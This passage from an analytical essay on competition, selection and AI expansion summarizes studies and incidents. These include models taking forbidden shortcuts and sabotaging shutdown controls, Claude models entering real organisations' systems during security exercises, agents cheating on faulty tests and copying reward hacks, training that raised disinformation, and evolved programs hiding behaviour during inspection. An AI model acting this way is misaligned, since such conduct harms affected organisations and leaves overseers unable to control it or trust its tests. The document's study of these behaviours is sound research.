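Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and they might do so before AI is very capable because they expect it to be. Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance could fail because the companies that profit from AI would gain the money to shape politics and opinion. But that explanation works best late in the process, when people have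 lost most of their economic power. Jedlička's objection is strong earlier on, while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes.

### The dangers of restricting competition

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least to keep out agents that want growth for its own sake. The limits might include caps on reproduction, settlement of space or military power, and bans on creating certain kinds of mind. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

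An attempt to impose such controls could produce tyranny, or a stagnant world where nobody is allowed to try anything new, as easily as a good outcome. People who favour the controls may be picturing the version they would like best. Suppose a well-run singleton would be worth 100, open competition 40 and a permanent tyranny 0. Trying to build a singleton then makes sense only if the chance of getting a well-run one is above 40%. If tyranny is worth −100 instead, the chance has to be above 70%.

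Nobody knows how bad open competition would be. Carlsmith points out that even agents that cared only about growth would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit one another. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would at least contain experience, and perhaps as much variety as an ecosystem, but it could also contain an enormous amount of suffering.

Some restrictions would require much less control than others. Bostrom says that a singleton could enforce a few basic rules and otherwise hardly affect its inhabitants' lives. Critch proposes reducing competitive pressure on production to a tolerable level, without trying to end it. Bostrom also says that whether only a singleton could control evolution doesn't settle what to do now, because creating one might allow an oppressive regime to become global and permanent.

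Agents with bounded goals would most easily accept a limited agreement. A tank agent gives up nothing if it and its neighbours agree to own no more than ten pumps each, as long as it can trust them to comply. An agent that wants as many pumps as possible gives up every pump beyond the tenth, so it has a reason to cheat for as long as the agreement lasts.

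## Experiments and incidents involving AI agents

Researchers can test parts of these arguments directly by putting AI agents in settings with or without rivals and choosing which agents to copy. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether the experiment leaves out rivals, copying or, in the simplest programs, goals.

### Lone agents with limited tasks

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or finishing an analysis before a machine shut down. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or tampering with a shutdown control. Each task also had eight versions, most of which prohibited the shortcut. Each model attempted every version three times, and the models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

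| Version of the task | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route works | 4 |
| The same, with stakes described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with stakes described as critical and existential | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

The models rarely took a shortcut that didn't help, and took it most often when nothing else would finish the task. Dramatic wording made almost no difference to how often they did so. Goal-driven behaviour would produce this pattern, but this is a modest form of it, because the agents were trying to finish their assigned work. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short of what the service needed and transferred exactly 500 from another team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

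Not every model that had a reason to take a shortcut took it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases of shortcut-taking, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut, even where the instructions allowed it. The models' training must have affected how they weighed finishing the task against other considerations. This weighing is the fourth step in the argument for instrumental convergence.

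Tests of whether models resist being shut down are harder to interpret. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then examined the same setting and, according to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the behaviour. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown may simply be putting the first instruction ahead of the second. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly cautions that a very small model's choice of "keep" over "stop" in invented scenarios does not demonstrate any motive to preserve itself.

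### Tasks that an agent cannot finish

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find one piece of hidden information on a fictional company's machines. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. There were seven runs, each with a single copy of a model working for 10 to 34 hours.

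The goal was limited, since a model that found the information would have had nothing left to do. But in three of the four incidents, the model went beyond its assigned target only after it had failed there or could no longer reach the target. A goal that takes few resources to satisfy does little to restrain an agent that cannot satisfy it. For the same reason, a tank agent with a cracked tank could keep buying pumps indefinitely, unless each pump had some downside for it.

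Giving the agent a way to stop made a large difference. An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. When Anthropic replayed that moment and told the model it could end the task without penalty, the model quit within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to quit during the actual incident, but a second configuration error prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run and meanwhile entered someone else's machine.

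Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran more tests on the two Gemini models. With the approved route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. That fell to four of 18 when the models had an approved way to report the problem. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and none tried to hide what they had done. Claude Mythos 5 came closest to gathering resources when it looked for money to pay for a service it needed. When that failed, it found a free alternative.

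The models tended to continue with whatever they were already doing, so pursuit of the goal may not fully explain why they kept going. The investigators replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

The models' own explanations are unreliable evidence of their motives. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had often described the internet as a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation. When separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each piece of evidence on its own, they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the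 model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

It is also unclear whether every model thought it was alone. The research model assumed nearby machines were targets assigned to other competitors in the exercise, but it entered them to look for the information, not to hinder those competitors.

To measure how common such behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they said the setting was simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident that didn't involve a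 configuration error, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### Rivals in simulated societies

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on a grid with a limited number of food sites. Each turn, an agent used up some food and could gather, move, attack, trade, rest or train. Agents that ran out of food died. The prompts gave no advice on strategy. In a later version of the game, agents could also send messages and reproduce. Half of them could propose mating, and the other half could accept or refuse.

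| Game | Food used per turn | Length in turns | Attacks | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, first run | 2 | 60 | 76 | 11 |
| Survival, second run | 2 | 60 | 85 | 12 |
| Survival | 5 | 60 | 61 | 29 |
| Survival | 7 | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| Mating | 2 | 40 | 0 | 6 |

Attacks made up between 9% and 14% of actions in the survival games, compared with about 17% if agents had chosen at random from the six actions. Attacks were about 12% or 13% of actions when agents used two units of food a turn, and about 9% when they used seven. If scarcity had caused the attacks, the proportion should have risen as agents needed more food. The games therefore show that these agents would attack one another, but give little reason to think that scarcity was the cause.

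The absence of attacks in the mating game is more striking. Low food needs can't explain it, since agents with the same needs attacked 76 and 85 times in the survival game. Pasichnyk suggests that agents avoided harming potential mates, which is plausible because each could benefit from keeping the others alive. But this was a single run, and it also used a smaller grid, a newer version of the software and two extra actions, any of which might have affected the result. Selection is an unlikely explanation, because only three offspring were born, and they inherited a mix of their parents' attribute scores, such as strength and charisma, rather than their strategies.

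Neither game shows what the agents would have done without rivals. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also kept rivals present throughout, but varied what the agents valued. In the main experiments, 25 agents running on GPT-4o shared three factories. Each agent used about one unit of resources a day, and a factory became more efficient as more agents worked there. Agents could give resources away, spend them to add a new resident, or attack. A successful attacker removed the victim and took everything it had.

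The rules made conflict likely. The factories could produce a little under 25 units a day at best, and only about 17 if workers spread themselves evenly, so they couldn't feed all 25 agents indefinitely. An agent lost nothing when its attack failed, apart from any retaliation later. If it attacked a neighbour with the same holdings, it had an even chance of gaining about eight days' food. In the hawk-dove game, selection favours hawks when losing a fight does little harm, and this society was an extreme case.

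Even so, the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their values. The population was more stable when prompts told agents to value other people's welfare, and collapsed rapidly when prompts told them to reject it. Betrayal correlated strongly with prompts that favoured power (0.87), and equally strongly but negatively with prompts that rejected it. Zhang and colleagues found broadly similar effects on population when they used a Mistral model. Agents with different goals can therefore respond very differently to the same rivals.

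The prompts may explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues told agents in the power condition to pursue dominance and to believe that strength determines who survives. They also told every agent that holding more cash would improve its chances in a fight, and instructed it to stay in character. An agent that attacks after reading this may just be following instructions. In the condition without power, they told agents to prize equality and resist any pursuit of superiority, which is more than removing a value. They report that this weakened the agents' incentive to expand and that the population kept shrinking, but an agent with a bounded goal need not object to hierarchy.

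Expansionary behaviour could also come from habits that models learn from human writing. Pasichnyk calls a model's training data its "genetic memory" and cites an earlier simulation in which GPT-4o and Gemini agents attacked more than 80% of the time when resources were scarce. Those agents may have been copying how characters in stories and games behave when food runs out. Biological and cultural evolution partly shaped human habits, so a model could learn a habit that selection produced in people even if no selection had acted on AI systems.

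### Selection without goals

The clearest examples of expansion through selection involve programs too simple to have goals. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and released it into a simulated computer called Tierra. Copying errors produced variants, and the system deleted mostly older programs when its memory filled up. Soon there were parasites of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to them. In one run, a complete self-copying program shrank to 22 instructions. Shorter programs took less time to copy, so lineages could grow even as each member took up less memory.

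In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues used Avida, a later system of the same kind, to show that the program that copies itself fastest does not always win. They had fast-copying programs that were easily damaged by errors compete with slower, more robust ones. The fast programs won when errors were rare, but the slower ones won when errors were common because more of their offspring still worked.

Selection can also start without anyone designing the first self-copying program. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a simulated memory with short random programs that could run and overwrite one another. None could copy itself at first, and the researchers did not reward copying. Self-copying programs still emerged in many runs and took over the memory.

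Attempts to limit growth can also select for hidden growth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to prevent programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's inputs, while continuing to multiply elsewhere. Once the test's inputs matched those of the normal environment, some programs evolved to speed up only part of the time, so some of their copies passed the test.

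This weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness. Avida's programs had no intentions, yet a single flawed test was enough to favour those that behaved differently during inspection. But both Avida and Tierra were built to let programs copy themselves freely, which AI developers generally don't allow. They show what selection can do when copying is easy, but not how often AI systems will be able to copy themselves that easily.

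### Training and imitation

Training a single AI model on its successful outputs can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each item, the model wrote two messages and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages, and in one version also on the readers' reasons. In the prompts, they told the models to stay truthful.

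| Outputs containing false claims | Before training | After training on winners | After training on winners and readers' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama, social media | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, but most posts still contained none. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience didn't always require deception. Where deception increased, the readers may have been selecting for persuasive writing, with false claims as a side effect. The experiment lacks a neutral condition like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, in which the model trains on messages chosen at random. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from rewarding the winners and how much from retraining alone.

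The models in this experiment didn't gather any resources, and the fact that they were trained to win doesn't show that they came to want to win. But training can change what a model will do to finish a task. Anthropic tested models in a simplified simulation of an attack on another company. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored did so in 38% of runs.

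Behaviour can also spread between agents without retraining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which a program could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. The study covered 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

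Agents copied cheats partly because the cheats had succeeded. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so after reading that an audit had reversed the decision to accept it. Users in a market might similarly copy whichever AI system did well. But a third of agents also cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, perhaps because the cheats showed them a way to pass the test. A habit of hoarding could spread the same way among agents that could read each other's plans, whether or not it had worked.

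The cheating did not persist enough for selection to build on it. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several 256-agent networks. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In Lewontin's terms, the trait varied and spread but was barely heritable. Agents that keep a permanent shared memory might pass it on more reliably.

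### Varying all three causes

None of these experiments varied goals, rivals and inheritance independently, or measured how much an agent took beyond what its task required. A simulated region of water systems could do both. Each system would have to keep a tank full for a season and could acquire pumps, land and computers. The experimenters would vary:

- **Goals.** Some systems would aim to keep the tank full with a probability of at least 99%, and would lose a point for each resource they held. Others would try to store as much water as possible.
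- **Rivals.** Some systems would have a region to themselves and know it. Others would share wells and suppliers with four competitors.
- **Inheritance.** In one condition, every season would start with the original systems. In another, altered copies of the most successful systems would replace the least successful. In a third, the same number of replacements would happen at random.

Selection can act on systems that have no rivals. The experimenters would run each system in a separate region and copy the successful ones into new regions. The systems would never affect each other, so none would have a rival to respond to. Random replacement would be the neutral baseline, as it was for Pilgrim and colleagues.

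The main measure would be the resources a system held beyond the minimum its task required. If pumps fail 10% of the time, a lone system needs two pumps to be 99% sure of a full tank, so a system with nine has seven more than it needs. Rivals may raise that minimum. If a competitor might buy up the supply, and the system needed six pumps to remain 99% sure, four of the seven extra pumps would be protection against the competitor and three would need another explanation.

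With invented results for the average number of pumps beyond two, the comparison might look like this:

| | No inheritance | Random replacement | Selective replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded goal, alone | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bounded goal, with rivals | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Unbounded goal, alone | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Unbounded goal, with rivals | 45 | 46 | 60 |

Without rivals or inheritance, the unbounded goal adds 40 pumps. Rivals lead a bounded system to add four. Selection adds three pumps to bounded systems without rivals but eight to those with rivals (13 minus 5). Rivals and selection would therefore reinforce each other, perhaps because a system that hoards also leaves less for its competitors. An experiment that changed only one cause at a time would not reveal this.

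The results would also depend on what the copying process could alter. In one version, it could change a system's methods but not its stated goal, and in another it could change both. If hoarding spread equally far in both versions, selection could produce it without changing the goal. Experimenters could then give each system from the last generation its own region and the original bounded goal, and compare these systems with the first generation. Systems that kept hoarding would have an inherited habit that no longer depended on rivals.

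Several controls would help rule out the other explanations. The standard prompts would avoid words such as "survive" and "attack", and a second set would include them to measure their effect. Some systems would manage abstract numbered units instead of water, to reduce the influence of stories about scarcity. Every system would be able to quit without penalty, since agents that can't finish or abandon a task may keep acquiring things for that reason alone. For comparison, the experiment should also include simple agents trained from scratch without any human text, models from several developers, and versions of the same model with and without training that rewards winning.

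The experimenters would need to repeat each condition with many separate populations, because agents that copy or compete with one another are not independent observations. Running 20 populations in each of the 12 conditions, with 20 systems per population and 25 seasons, would require 120,000 system-seasons. That looks feasible even if each system made several decisions per season, since Zhang and colleagues made about 1.14 million requests to language models for their 312 runs.

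The most informative result would come from bounded systems that face both rivals and selective replacement. If, after 25 seasons, they held only as many pumps as they needed for protection, their limited goal would have continued to restrain them under both pressures. If their holdings were still rising while the threat from their neighbours stayed the same, selection would be making them more expansionist than their situation required.
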